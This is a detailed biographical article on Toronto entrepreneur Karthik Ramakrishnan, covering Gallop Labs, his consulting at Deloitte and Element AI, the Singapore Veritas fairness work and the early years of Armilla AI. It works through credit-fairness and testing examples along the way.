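# Karthik Ramakrishnan: from enterprise AI consulting to founding Armilla AI

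## Career in outline, education and first companies

Karthik Ramakrishnan is a Toronto technology entrepreneur and the chief executive of Armilla AI, which insures businesses against liability for the failures of their artificial intelligence systems. According to Armilla AI (2026), its policy covers losses when, for example, a customer sues over bad advice from a company's chatbot or an automated agent discloses confidential data.

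The insurance industry calls this affirmative AI liability insurance, meaning a policy that explicitly names AI failures as covered causes of loss. The word "affirmative" distinguishes it from older policies that don't mention AI. Most businesses already carry insurance for data breaches and professional errors, and much of it was written before anyone thought to address AI. The law firm Fenwick describes the result as ambiguity about what such policies cover. Insurers are now removing that ambiguity, sometimes by expressly covering AI but more often by excluding it. Armilla's sales pitch relies on the same ambiguity. In *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*, the company urges software vendors to ask their brokers whether the policy defines "caused by AI" or leaves the insurer to decide what it means after a claim arrives.

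Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that selects and prices risks on behalf of insurers. It is also a Lloyd's coverholder, authorized to issue policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Those insurers, rather than Armilla, bear the losses. The Lloyd's page on the company, *Armilla AI*, lists it under both descriptions and gives 2020 as its founding year and Canada as its head office.

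The company also does model evaluation, which means testing AI systems for accuracy, robustness, bias and similar properties. It sells performance warranties, which promise to repay the buyer of an AI product the licence fee if the product does not perform as stated.

### The career in dates

Ramakrishnan came to insurance after years in mobile apps, advertising software and consulting. The fullest set of dates is in *Karthik Ramakrishnan*, a page on the recruiting site Weekday that appears to copy his LinkedIn profile. It therefore counts as a self-written biography, meaning one supplied by its subject or the subject's company. It is good evidence of what Ramakrishnan claims, but it doesn't confirm that the claims are true.

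The copy is also out of date in at least one place. It lists Ramakrishnan as Armilla's chief product officer, but The Leadership in Insurance Podcast's *The Future of AI Insurance* (2023) had already introduced him as chief executive in October 2023. Hemmadi (2024) also called him chief executive a year later, in *Armilla AI hires TD executive as it chases insurance business*, for the Canadian business site The Logic.

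| Years | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Ivey Business School | MBA student |
| 2010–2012 | Xtreme Labs | Director, product innovation |
| 2010–2012 | Hatch Labs | General manager and director of product development |
| 2011–2013 | Blu Trumpet | Co-founder, chief operating officer, head of product |
| 2013 | Betaworks | General manager of Poncho, a weather service |
| 2013–2016 | Gallop Labs | Co-founder and chief executive |
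| 2016–2017 | Deloitte | Senior manager |
| 2017–2020 | Element AI | Vice-president, head of industry solutions and advisory |
| 2017–2021 | Perpetua Labs | Adviser |
| 2020– | Armilla AI | Co-founder; chief product officer, later chief executive |

Several of these jobs overlap. Xtreme Labs, a Toronto app developer, and the internet company IAC together ran Hatch Labs, a New York incubator for mobile startups. Blu Trumpet was one of the startups Hatch Labs produced, so the three entries for 2010 to 2013 may describe one continuous period of work at related companies.

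### Education

Ramakrishnan's MBA is his only qualification with a better source than a biography. *Karthik Ramakrishnan*, a profile on the website of the University of Western Ontario's Ivey Business School, lists the degree as "MBA '09". The school repeated the year in March 2026 in *Ivey launches AI Fellows Program to shape the future of business education*, which named him among sixteen advisers from business and technology. The school is in a position to know who graduated and when, but the rest of the profile is less trustworthy because it praises his leadership of Armilla in the company's own marketing language.

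Neither Ivey nor Weekday lists a first degree for Ramakrishnan. The notes to Shift AI Podcast's *A Responsible Approach to AI* mention his education, early work in startups and an IPO, but don't name the school or the company.

That IPO may belong to a period missing from Weekday's list of jobs, which begins only in 2010. According to Ivey's page, Ramakrishnan has spent two decades in technology, which would have to include earlier jobs, before the MBA. The page also gives a figure of more than fifteen years of work on artificial intelligence, which is harder to reconcile with the list. Fifteen years before 2026 is 2011, when Ramakrishnan was helping to distribute mobile apps. The first company on the list with press coverage of a machine-learning product is Gallop Labs, two or three years later. The figure is not far wrong, but it seems to count the whole mobile period as AI.

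### Three companies or four

The biographies also differ on how many companies Ramakrishnan has founded. MaRS's *Karthik Ramakrishnan*, a speaker page from the Toronto innovation centre, describes him as a "3x founder", while Worth's *Karthik Ramakrishnan*, from the American business magazine, describes him as a "4x founder". The two texts are otherwise almost identical, down to the phrase about building two AI-first companies in ten years, so they clearly share an origin and somebody changed the number. Advocis' *Karthik Ramakrishnan*, a conference biography from the Canadian association of financial advisers, refers to "multiple AI-first companies" without giving a number, and Ivey's page does much the same.

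Three companies are easy to identify: Blu Trumpet, Gallop Labs and Armilla. Gallop and Armilla are presumably the two AI-first ones. None of the biographies names a fourth, so three is the number to use until one turns up. Poncho could be the fourth, since a general manager who starts a product inside a larger firm might later call that founding, but this is a guess that Weekday's entry doesn't support.

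Ramakrishnan's role at Perpetua Labs, which makes software for managing advertising on e-commerce sites, does not fill the gap either. MaRS and Worth both list it with Element AI under "executive and advisory roles", and Weekday gives his title as "Advisor" from 2017 to 2021. He worked full-time at Element AI for most of that period. Weekday also lists him on the advisory board of MatchFuel in 2011 and 2012.

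Little public information is available about Blu Trumpet, a New York company that Hatch Labs incubated in January 2011. In a press release about a partnership with the app-building service Infinite Monkeys, Blu Trumpet described its product as an "app recommendation wall", a screen inside one app that advertised others. The app's publisher earned money from the wall, and the advertiser gained new users without buying banner ads.

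The release quotes the chief executive, Nina Sodhi, and does not mention Ramakrishnan, but such announcements rarely list every founder, so the omission proves little. His role is also uncertain. Weekday lists him as co-founder, chief operating officer and head of product, while a shorter founder profile online lists him as chief technology officer. Weekday's description fits better with his MBA and series of product jobs. According to Weekday, which gives no price or date, a company called Breaktime Studios later acquired Blu Trumpet.

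### Gallop Labs: origins and product

The evidence is better for Gallop Labs, because journalists covered the company while Ramakrishnan was running it. Gallop sold marketing analytics to mobile app publishers. It developed inside BNOTIONS, a Toronto firm that built apps and analytics for corporate clients. *Gallop Labs bursts out of the gates*, an article in the Canadian marketing magazine Strategy, traces it to a service for those clients that became a separate company in January 2014.

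Farzana Nasser, Gallop's chief strategy officer, gave the company an earlier starting point in a farewell note on HackerNoon, which she signed as its founder after its sale in 2016. She traced the idea to a conversation four years before with her brother Alkarim Nasser, who ran BNOTIONS, and his business partner Paul Crowe. She wrote the business plan as her master's thesis at New York University and launched Gallop as a division of BNOTIONS in 2013. She did not include Ramakrishnan in her account of Gallop's beginnings, and referred to him only later, without naming him, when she listed "hiring a CEO" among the company's achievements.

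The press, however, regularly called Ramakrishnan a co-founder, and so does his own profile. Both descriptions could be fair. Startups often give the title to an executive who joins before the company becomes independent. When Gallop was sold, Ramakrishnan spoke of what it had developed "over the past 2 years", which suggests a start around the time of the spin-out. But Nasser was there, and nobody seems to have contradicted her in print. If she is right, Ramakrishnan helped turn an existing idea into an independent company but did not originate the idea.

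App publishers spend money getting people to install their apps, but many of those people soon stop using them. Alkarim Nasser explained how Gallop's product addressed this problem in *Gallop Labs is betting on big data to crack mobile marketing*, an article on the Canadian startup news site BetaKit. The customer first picked the events in its app that mattered most, such as a subscription or a shared article. Gallop's software then looked for patterns linking different behaviours. Nasser's example was that users who share more will also read more. The software used these patterns to predict which users were likely to become heavy users and which were likely to leave, so that the publisher could offer the second group an incentive before they left.

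Gallop used the same data to build a profile of an app's best users and aim ads, mainly on Facebook and Twitter, at people who resembled them. It also compared costs, since, according to Strategy, emailing someone already on the publisher's list might be cheaper than showing that person a paid ad when they were unlikely to respond.

Ramakrishnan told BetaKit that Gallop had raised customer retention for the e-book company Kobo and cut the cost of each installation "significantly", but he gave no figures. Gallop won a Facebook innovation award for helping a music app gain users. BetaKit reported that it was also named Canada's Most Innovative Company at the 2014 Canadian Innovation Exchange, a showcase for startups, though the company that later bought Gallop described it as "one of" the most innovative.

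### Money and customers

In late 2014 Gallop raised $2 million in seed funding. The venture capital firms Golden Venture Partners and Mantella Venture Partners led the round, according to BetaKit's *Gallop Labs raises $2 Million seed round*. The individual investors included Allen Lau of the storytelling site Wattpad and Albert Lai, chief executive of Big Viking Games, an Ontario maker of social and mobile games. At the same time, Alkarim Nasser stepped down as managing partner of BNOTIONS to become Gallop's full-time head of product. By then Gallop's customers included The New York Times, the Associated Press and AccuWeather.

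In February 2015 an extension brought the total to $2.5 million. The new money came partly from the founders of two other Canadian startups, Vidyard and BufferBox, and partly from a provincial government fund. Neither BetaKit nor Strategy specified whether the figure was in US or Canadian dollars, a difference of roughly a fifth at early 2015 exchange rates.

Gallop planned to move in 2015 from large publishers to smaller apps with 100,000 to 750,000 monthly users, and within a year the company was for sale.

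### The sale to Big Viking Games

Lai's Big Viking Games bought Gallop in January 2016. Lai was by then an investor in Gallop and one of its customers, and had been introducing its managers to other possible buyers before he saw a use for its data scientists at his own company. BrainStation's *Big Viking Games Acquires Gallop Labs* reported that the price was undisclosed. BetaKit's *Gallop Labs “sold for parts” to Big Viking Games* put the number of people who moved at about ten, while GamesIndustry.biz's *Big Viking Games buys Gallop Labs*, citing the technology site TechCrunch, put it at six. Either way, Big Viking was mainly buying a technical team. The chief data scientist, Naeem Lakhani, was the only founding executive who moved.

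Ramakrishnan did not join Big Viking after it bought Gallop. Earlier that month he had called the deal a "perfect union" in an interview with BetaKit, and said Gallop expected trouble raising its next round in a tightening market. After the sale, he told BetaKit that he had planned to leave from the start and that Big Viking was not the right fit for him. But unnamed sources told BetaKit that he learned after the acquisition that Big Viking was not taking him on. BetaKit also noted that he could not clearly explain why he had not mentioned the plan before.

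The same sources blamed the sale on a poor working relationship between Ramakrishnan and Alkarim Nasser, who had left his daily role in May 2015 but kept a seat on the board. They said the rift drove Nasser out, investors lost interest after he left, and he then pressed for a sale. Both men denied that a bad relationship had caused Nasser's departure.

Lai defended both founders. He told BetaKit that buyers of young companies usually want the engineers but not the business side. After the article appeared, he sent a statement praising the founders for what they had built. He also objected to the headline's suggestion that he had bought only parts.

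This is hard to settle from outside. The several people BetaKit spoke to agreed with one another, including a venture capitalist who had considered investing in Gallop. But none of them let their names be used with the accusation, and people in a small startup scene may all be repeating the same story. Lai spoke on the record, but he had good reason to be kind, since he was the buyer, an investor and, by his own description, a close friend of Gallop's executives.

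The most useful source is probably Farzana Nasser, who also left when the company was sold. In the HackerNoon note, she wrote that Gallop had been "plagued by internal misalignment" and advised other founders to keep management lean. She blamed no one by name and also listed established competitors and a fast-changing industry among the company's troubles. Her note makes it likely that the leadership disagreed about something important, but it does not show who was at fault or that the disagreement mattered more than the competition.

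Big Viking Games (2016) announced the purchase on 27 January and quoted Ramakrishnan, still titled Gallop's chief executive, on the team's excitement for "the new chapter". The announcement did not mention that he would not be part of that chapter. By the end of the year he had joined the consulting firm Deloitte.

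## Consulting at Deloitte and Element AI

From 2016 to 2020 Ramakrishnan advised large companies on artificial intelligence, first at Deloitte in Toronto and then at Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI advice and software. His job at Element AI is better documented, because the company issued press releases, one of which quotes him, and its partners wrote about their joint work. Almost all the evidence for his job at Deloitte comes from biographies he wrote himself.

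### Deloitte

Ramakrishnan joined Deloitte in 2016, after the sale of Gallop Labs, and left in 2017. Weekday gives only the years, so he could have been there from a few weeks to nearly two years. MaRS calls the job "a stint", which suggests the shorter end of that range. He was a senior manager, a role that usually ranks below partner and involves running client projects.

Digital Podcast's *Discussion with @Deloitte's @Muks7 & @_kramki on enterprise #AI & #machinelearning*, an undated episode listing, is evidence of Ramakrishnan's Deloitte job from outside the biographies. It describes him as an expert on the subject. The hosts aimed the episode at executives who were wondering whether to use AI, especially in financial services. Digital Podcast lists him on a later episode as "Karthik Ramakrishnan of Element AI", which matches the order of jobs on Weekday. The hosts probably took the introduction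 from their guest, but this was their third session with Deloitte, so they are unlikely to have been wrong about who worked there.

His work at the firm is less certain. A founder profile on the site Startup Intros credits him with helping to set up Deloitte's "global product factory and AI offerings". Nobody seems to have checked that page carefully, since its heading calls him a partner at the venture capital firm IVP and its text calls him an executive of Armilla. Deloitte has advertised an "AI Factory" within its Omnia AI practice in Canada, but only the similar name connects it with Ramakrishnan.

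The claim is supported only by Ramakrishnan's own description of himself, but it isn't extravagant. "Helped set up" could mean a large role or a few months on a committee, and a former startup chief executive who had worked on a machine-learning product would have been a natural person to ask.

### Element AI

Ramakrishnan moved to Element AI in 2017, when it was about a year old. Scotiabank Digital Banking Lab's *Element AI* (2018), a profile compiled by two students for a research centre at his old business school, names four co-founders. Jean-François Gagné was chief executive, Nicolas Chapados ran the science and Anne Martel ran operations. The fourth, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and later invested in Armilla.

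Element AI built AI systems for corporations that could not easily build their own. Insurers wanted to reduce fraud, banks to understand how customers spent money, and retailers and manufacturers to cut waste in their supply chains. The students described its prices as "deliberately vague and unstated". By December 2018 the company had 331 employees and offices in Montreal, London, Toronto, Singapore and South Korea.

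In June 2017, Element AI raised US$102 million, at the time the largest first major round of venture capital for any AI startup. A second round closed in September 2019 and raised C$200 million, or about US$151 million according to CDPQ's *Element AI Raises CAD $200M (US $151.4M) Series B Round*. CDPQ, which manages Quebec's public pension money, was one of the investors. Osler's *Element AI Inc*, a law firm's note on the deal, lists the consulting firm McKinsey as another and says the money was meant to speed up deployment and commercialisation.

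In November 2020, the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI. Weekday lists Ramakrishnan as leaving the company and starting Armilla that year, but it gives no months, so it is unclear whether he left before the sale or because of it.

Sources give different titles for his role at Element AI. Weekday lists him as "VP, Head of Industry Solutions & Advisory" for the whole period, while a press release of 13 May 2020 from Element AI (2020) calls him "Vice President, Head of AI Strategy and Enablement". The release is better evidence for that date because his employer issued it. The Startup Intros profile adds that he led "go-to-market teams" and handled AI strategy for financial institutions and regulators. These could all be descriptions of the same job, in which he advised large organisations on what to do with AI. Element AI also sold these organisations the tools to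 carry out that work.

### The AI Maturity Framework

The May 2020 release announced the AI Maturity Framework, a free white paper and online tool for companies to assess how ready they were to use AI. Ramakrishnan, its spokesman, argued that AI had spread unevenly because putting it to work is "as much about organizational factors as it is technical ones", and that companies had few resources to help them with the organisational part.

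The framework's five dimensions were strategy, data, technology, people and governance. They were separate because a company can be strong in one and weak in another. For instance, it might employ excellent data scientists but have nobody accountable for a model's mistakes.

The white paper also described stages that companies move through and offered advice on getting from each to the next. The release does not list the stages, but its survey figures suggest that a company first experiments with AI in a lab, then formalises how it will deploy AI, and eventually runs and expands AI systems in its everyday business.

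Those figures came from a survey that Element AI had been running since 2019, with 200 senior decision-makers, mainly in North America. It found that 79 percent of organisations had not got beyond experimenting and 14 percent were formalising their approach. Fewer than one in ten, presumably the remaining 7 percent (14 respondents), were mature enough to run AI in production and scale it up.

There is no sign that the 200 executives were a random sample. If they had been, the margin of error would be tolerable, at about three and a half points either way on the 7 percent and between five and six on the 79 percent. It's hard to say which way the sample is biased. Executives who answer an AI company's questions about AI are probably keener on the subject than most, which would make the true situation worse than the survey suggests. But they may also be the ones looking for help, while companies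 with strong teams ignored the invitation, which would bias the results the other way. Each respondent was also judging a whole organisation, perhaps without first-hand knowledge.

Element AI also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sold help with getting past the experimental stage and found that nearly four in five companies were stuck there. The broad finding, that many more companies were trying AI than running it at scale, is still plausible for 2020. But the exact percentages are not very reliable, and the industry benchmarks promised in the release would have been even less so, because 200 people spread across several industries leaves at most a few dozen in each.

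In a later survey, Weill, Woerner and Sebastian (2024), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put only 28 percent of enterprises in the first of four stages, "Experiment and Prepare". The drop from Element AI's 79 percent doesn't measure progress, because the two scales differ. According to MIT Sloan, the MIT model counts building pilots and capabilities as a later stage, before scaling up, while Element AI would probably have classed many of those pilots as experimenting. Element AI's figures are also dated, since they describe companies before ChatGPT existed.

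### Fairness for Singapore's banks

On 28 May 2020, two weeks after the maturity framework, Element AI announced that it was working with Veritas, a project of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. In 2018 the authority had published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for the use of AI in finance. Under the fairness principles, a bank's AI should not systematically disadvantage any person or group unless the bank can justify it. The bank must also justify using personal attributes as inputs, and keep checking its data, models and decisions.

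These principles are hard to apply because they don't specify what counts as a disadvantage or what would justify one. The authority set up Veritas, a consortium of about 25 banks, insurers and technology firms, to turn the principles into guidance a bank could follow.

The consortium divided the first phase between two teams. Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics* reported that Element AI and United Overseas Bank (UOB), a Singaporean bank, took credit scoring, which estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. HSBC, Gradient Institute (an Australian non-profit) and the insurer IAG's innovation lab took customer marketing. Element AI and UOB focused on unsecured lending, meaning loans made without collateral.

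They expected to publish in the second half of 2020. The consortium released two white papers and open-source code on 6 January 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The assessment method has five parts, which Li, in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a set of slides from the authority, labels A to E:

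- A: describe the system's objectives and context
- B: examine the data and models for unintended bias
- C: measure disadvantage
- D: justify the use of personal attributes
- E: examine how the bank monitors the system

In practice, the people who build and run the system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor then judges how well the system meets the principles. McCalman (2021) explained Gradient Institute's thinking behind the method in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*. Its designers refused to impose a single measure of fairness, because every measure implies an ethical position and no method could pick the right one for every system. The bank has to "stake a claim" about what it considers fair and then supply evidence that its system behaves accordingly.

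### A worked example

Two common measures in this field are statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that a lender approves, and equality of odds, which compares the lender's error rates in each group. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024) cites earlier research that applied both to credit scoring. A small example shows why the two are usually incompatible.

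The numbers here are invented. A bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 80 applicants would repay and 20 would default. In group B, 60 would repay and 40 would default. In both groups, the bank's model approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal approval rate |
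|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, approved | 72 (90%) | 54 (90%) | 58 (97%) |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, approved | 4 (20%) | 8 (20%) | 18 (45%) |
| Total approved | 76 | 62 | 76 |

The middle column passes the error-rate test exactly. A creditworthy person has the same chance of a loan in either group. But the bank approves 76 percent of group A and 62 percent of group B, so the middle column fails the approval-rate test by 14 points.

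That gap equals the difference between the model's approval rates for good and bad risks (90 minus 20 percent) multiplied by the difference between the groups' repayment rates (80 minus 60 percent), or 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the model approves good and bad risks equally often, which would make the model useless.

Suppose the bank then lowers its bar for group B until it approves 76 applicants there too, as in the last column. It now turns away two creditworthy people from group B instead of six, but it lends to 18 people who will default instead of eight. A default hurts the borrower as well as the bank, so whether group B gains depends on how much worse it is to take on a loan one can't repay than to miss out on a loan one could have repaid. McCalman called such trade-offs an unsolved problem, which is why the Veritas method has banks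 list a system's harms and benefits before choosing a measure.

The table does not show that a real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and so has to estimate part of its error rate. The bank also has to consider profit. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) used seven real data sets to compare methods for making credit models fairer, and treated the trade-off between fairness and profit as a decision for managers and regulators.

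### How far the method went

The obvious weakness of the Veritas approach is that the bank chooses the standard the assessor judges it by. McCalman's defence was that an expert can check whether the system meets the bank's stated aims, while outsiders can argue about whether those aims are fair. But outsiders can do that only if they can see the aims. Both the assessments and their publication were voluntary, and McCalman could only express the hope that banks would publish them.

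The published case studies were also limited because the teams used synthetic and open data. A real assessment would have exposed a bank's customers and business plans. The banks ran internal assessments of similar systems, and Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance* mentions trials on live systems at two large banks. So the method was used on real lending or marketing systems, but the public can inspect only the demonstrations.

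The consortium improved the fairness assessment in version 2.0 of the Veritas Toolkit and added assessments for the other three principles, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*. The underlying problem is still open. In July 2026, Chhun, Fliche and Uri again asked how firms can distinguish between customers by risk, as they must to stay in business, without treating some of them unfairly. Their discussion paper, *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, was published by the French financial supervisor.

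### Who wrote the white papers

According to the Startup Intros profile, Ramakrishnan "authored and published" one of the "widely cited whitepapers" on evaluating the fairness of AI models and on enterprise AI strategy. The profile gives no title, and its description may combine two Element AI white papers, the Veritas work on fairness and the AI Maturity Framework on strategy.

His link to the maturity paper is stronger. He presented it to the press, and it drew on the experience of Element AI's "advisory and enablement practice", which his job title suggests he ran. He may well have written some or all of it, though the release credits the paper to the company and names no author.

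There is less evidence of Ramakrishnan's involvement in the fairness work. Element AI's Veritas announcement quoted Gagné and a UOB executive, Johnson Poh, but not him. *Assessing AI Fairness in Finance* (McCalman, Steinberg and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the method by members of the team for the magazine *Computer*, lists six authors, and he is not among them. Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022) lists some of the collaborators under ServiceNow, Element AI's new owner. Ramakrishnan's absence doesn't rule out a contribution, since he was at Armilla by then and a four-page article would not have had room for everyone who worked on the original papers.

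Ramakrishnan could plausibly have contributed to the Veritas papers. If he did lead Element AI's work with financial institutions and regulators, his side of the company would have handled a project for a central bank and a commercial bank. But he could have sold or supervised the project without writing its white paper. Until a title page or contributor list is found that names him, the papers are best credited to the consortium, and the part on credit scoring to Element AI and UOB.

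## Co-founding Armilla as a company that tested AI models

Ramakrishnan told RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, that the idea for Armilla came in "a round-about way" from the Singapore project with the monetary authority. Officials there wanted to update their rules on model validation, a bank's check that a model works properly and meets the regulator's requirements. He described the project as work "we were doing", which is some evidence that he took part in it, though "we" could mean Element AI as a whole.

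Ramakrishnan said that banks already employed validators, but very few data scientists rigorously stress-tested their own models. Ordinary software companies had long followed set routines for testing products before release, and he thought machine learning needed the same. Armilla set out to sell software for testing models in this way.

### The founding date

The company most likely began between May and November 2020. Armilla AI's *About Armilla*, the Lloyd's page and Preqin's investment database entry, *Armilla AI Inc*, all give 2020 as the founding year, though Lloyd's and Preqin may be repeating what the company told them.

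Some databases give an earlier founding date. femtech.health's *Armilla AI Company* lists 1 January 2019, which looks like the default when a database has only a year. Ramakrishnan was still Element AI's spokesman in May 2020, so a 2019 founding is hard to reconcile with his own career. The other founders could have started without him, but nothing else supports the 2019 date.

The most exact date comes from *Rahm Hafiz*, a page on the French-language financial site Zonebourse, which lists Hafiz as founder and head of technology from 1 May 2020. If that is right, the company existed, at least on paper, two weeks before Ramakrishnan presented the AI Maturity Framework for Element AI. The overlap would not be strange, since people often plan a company while still employed elsewhere.

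Armilla's time in an accelerator programme gives the other end of the range. Creative Destruction Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* lists Armilla among the 23 startups, out of 69 admitted, that graduated from its AI stream in the 2020–21 year. That year began on 17 November 2020 at the programme's Calgary site, according to the University of Calgary's *Creative Destruction Lab* (2020). Armilla may have attended another site, but if the calendars were similar, it had a business to pitch by about then. An incorporation record would settle the founding date.

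### The other two founders

Dan Adamson and Rahm Hafiz had already worked together at OutsideIQ, a Toronto startup, and then at the compliance firm Exiger, according to Borthwick (2021) in *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI*.

Adamson founded and ran OutsideIQ. Its main product, DDIQ, automated due diligence, the research a bank does on a customer or business partner before dealing with them. The software searched large amounts of text for signs of trouble, work otherwise done by human researchers. Exiger (2017) announced in April of that year that it had bought the company. In *Compliance firm Exiger to buy OutsideIQ*, the Reuters reporter Ho cited an unnamed person who put the price at C$30 million, about US$22 million. Adamson stayed on, and an author note from CBA Alberta, a branch of the Canadian Bar Association, describes him as president of DDIQ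 and Exiger's global head of cognitive computing.

Before OutsideIQ, Adamson was chief architect at Medstory, a specialised search startup that Microsoft bought, according to a self-written biography in a copy of Armilla's Y Combinator profile. The biography also lists several patents and a master's degree from Berkeley. Much less is public about Hafiz, beyond the two jobs he shared with Adamson and his post as Armilla's head of technology.

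Adamson and Hafiz had built software for banks' compliance departments, and Ramakrishnan had spent three years advising banks and other large organisations on how to use AI. This experience probably explains why they aimed their first product at bank validators.

### Who ran the company

Adamson was Armilla's first chief executive. Zonebourse lists him in the post "since incorporation", and Armilla AI's launch announcement of October 2021 gave him that title and called Ramakrishnan "CPO" (chief product officer). Adamson still held the post in June 2023, when he spoke for the company to Got (2023) in *Armilla AI launches AutoAlign product to help enterprises test generative AI*. Ramakrishnan succeeded him later that year.

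Ramakrishnan's own title is less clear. A Canadian Press story published on the day of the launch, *New Toronto company can alert firms to unintended consequences in their AI* (infonews.ca), called him chief business officer. The Y Combinator profile lists him as "President and Chief Business Officer". A chief product officer decides what a company builds and a chief business officer finds buyers for it, but one person could easily do both in a startup with a handful of staff. He may also have changed title around the launch, and some biographies may not have been updated.

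Ramakrishnan was one of three founders, and someone else ran the company for about its first three years. Later profiles skip this period. Advocis and BetaKit's 2024 article *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* both introduce him as "founder and CEO". Both titles were accurate by then, but a reader would naturally assume that he had founded the company alone and led it from the start.

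### How the testing platform worked

Armilla called its product a quality assurance platform for machine learning. A client opened up three things to it, according to infonews.ca: the AI system, the data used to train it, and the results it produced. The software then ran about fifty automated tests. The launch announcement names four main properties among those it checked:

- **Accuracy:** how often the model's predictions are right.
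- **Robustness:** whether the predictions hold up when the inputs are unusual or slightly altered.
- **Fairness:** whether the model treats some groups of people worse than others.
- **Data drift:** whether the data now coming in still resembles the data used in training. A credit model built in years of low unemployment can go wrong in a recession without anyone having touched it.

A trademarked component called FingerPrint identified the parts of a system that were most sensitive and most likely to cause trouble, so that the client could concentrate on them when monitoring the model in daily use. The announcement doesn't describe the method. It was probably some form of sensitivity analysis, in which a tester changes one input at a time and measures how much the output changes. If a trivial change in an applicant's income turns an approval into a refusal, the model needs a closer look at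 that point.

The platform logged every test, problem and fix, so that an auditor could later reconstruct what a company had known and done about its model's problems. Data scientists, managers, risk and compliance staff and executives could all see the same results as they came in. By September 2022 Armilla was also advertising automatic alerts when a model behaved abnormally.

The early sales pitch was mostly about speed. Creative Destruction Lab's entry, presumably written by the company, promised to cut validation "from several months to one hour". Ramakrishnan told the Canadian Press that a bank took six months to a year to check one model by hand, and that an average-sized bank had more than 400 models. At that rate, a bank checking every model once a year would have 200 to 400 validations under way at any moment, which fits his remark that large companies kept teams in the hundreds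 for this work. According to the accelerator's entry, some models also lost so much predictive power while waiting for approval that banks abandoned them.

The one-hour figure is believable for running fifty automated tests but much less believable for a whole validation, because someone still has to decide whether the model suits its purpose, which kind of fairness applies and whether a failed test matters. The Singapore method left those judgments to the bank and its assessor.

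### The two faults

At the launch, Ramakrishnan gave two examples of what the software could find: bias hidden in data that worked against new immigrants in credit decisions, and models that set higher home insurance prices for single women. Both examples come from the company, and no outsider appears to have checked either.

The credit example is the better explained of the two. The Canadian Press reported that Armilla had run its platform on a public set of German lending data, although the launch announcement gave the impression that the fault was in a client's system. The bank behind the data had removed immigration status so that its system could not discriminate on it. Armilla found that the system discriminated anyway, because the data still included people's housing and whether they lived in buildings with many tenants, both of which were closely correlated with being an immigrant.

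For example, suppose 80 of every 100 immigrants live in apartment blocks, but only 20 of every 100 other applicants do. The model isn't given immigration status, but it approves 50 percent of people in apartment blocks and 90 percent of everyone else. It will then approve 58 immigrants (40 from the blocks and 18 from elsewhere) and 82 others (10 and 72). A gap of 24 points remains after the column is deleted, and it is harder to find because a tester can't compare the two groups without knowing who belongs to which.

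Here too, software can't judge whether the gap is unfair. Armilla's example reasonably demonstrates that its platform could detect a known type of problem in a public data set, but it isn't evidence that the platform had protected any real borrower.

Ramakrishnan did not name an insurer or give a price difference in his insurance example, but simple tests can miss this kind of fault. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of four types of customer, and charges single women and married men $1,100 and single men and married women $900. Women and men then pay the same on average, as do single and married people. A test of sex alone or marital status alone would find no difference, and only a test of both together would show that single women pay $200 more than single men.

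### Early business

A month after the launch, Adamson told Borthwick that Armilla was starting with heavily regulated industries such as finance and was already working on uses in health care, human resources and manufacturing. He conceded that rivals sold tools that addressed bias, explained a model's decisions or managed approvals, but argued that Armilla's strength was combining them. Neither he nor the launch announcement named a customer.

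The company also sold audits alongside its software, according to *Bias in AI Program* (Woods, 2022), an article for the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Armilla was one of six companies that sent staff to the institute's five-week course on bias between February and April 2022. For its project, the team checked whether promotions in one set of personnel data had been fair to men and women, and tried corrections that included retraining the model. Adamson said the results, which the article doesn't give, raised "both ethical and technical issues".

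Armilla, which sold bias tests itself, took a course in bias that dealt with language and image models. Its published examples until then had been about credit and insurance. Adamson said he wanted his data scientists to keep up with the latest methods.

Armilla now says it completed more than 500 evaluations in regulated industries in its "first years". The company doesn't define an evaluation, which could be anything from a full audit to a single run of the software, so it's hard to tell from the number how much business it did.

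### The first money

The launch announcement reported $1.5 million in funding without specifying US or Canadian dollars. BetaKit later called it a pre-seed round, while Borthwick called it seed funding. The participating funds were American investor Naval Ravikant's Spearhead; Two Small Fish Ventures, run by Allen and Eva Lau of Wattpad; and C2 Ventures. The individual investors were Yoshua Bengio, Nicolas Chapados and Jean-François Gagné.

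Ramakrishnan had connections to at least four of these people. Allen Lau had invested in Gallop Labs in 2014, and Bengio, Chapados and Gagné co-founded Element AI. Their judgment still has some value, because they had been in a good position to see how he worked, and Lau invested again after Gallop's awkward end. But they were backing someone from their own circle, which is weaker evidence for the product than the same money from strangers would have been.

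Armilla then joined the winter 2022 batch of Y Combinator, the California programme that invests in very young companies and coaches them for a few months. According to the venture capital firm Wing's *What's next in the enterprise?*, Y Combinator chose the batch's 414 companies from more than 17,000 applications, or about one in 41. Armilla's acceptance shows that its founders impressed a selective investor, but not that its software worked, since Y Combinator routinely backs companies that have barely begun to sell anything.

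### Mila and Yoshua Bengio

On 8 September 2022, Armilla AI (2022) announced a partnership with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio had founded and still directed. The two planned joint research on detecting and reducing bias, and Armilla was to work with Mila's applied researchers on ways to test newer kinds of machine-learning systems. Mila published almost the same text on its own site, confirming that it had agreed to the partnership. Neither version mentions a budget, a timetable or assigned researchers, so the announcement is evidence only of what they planned.

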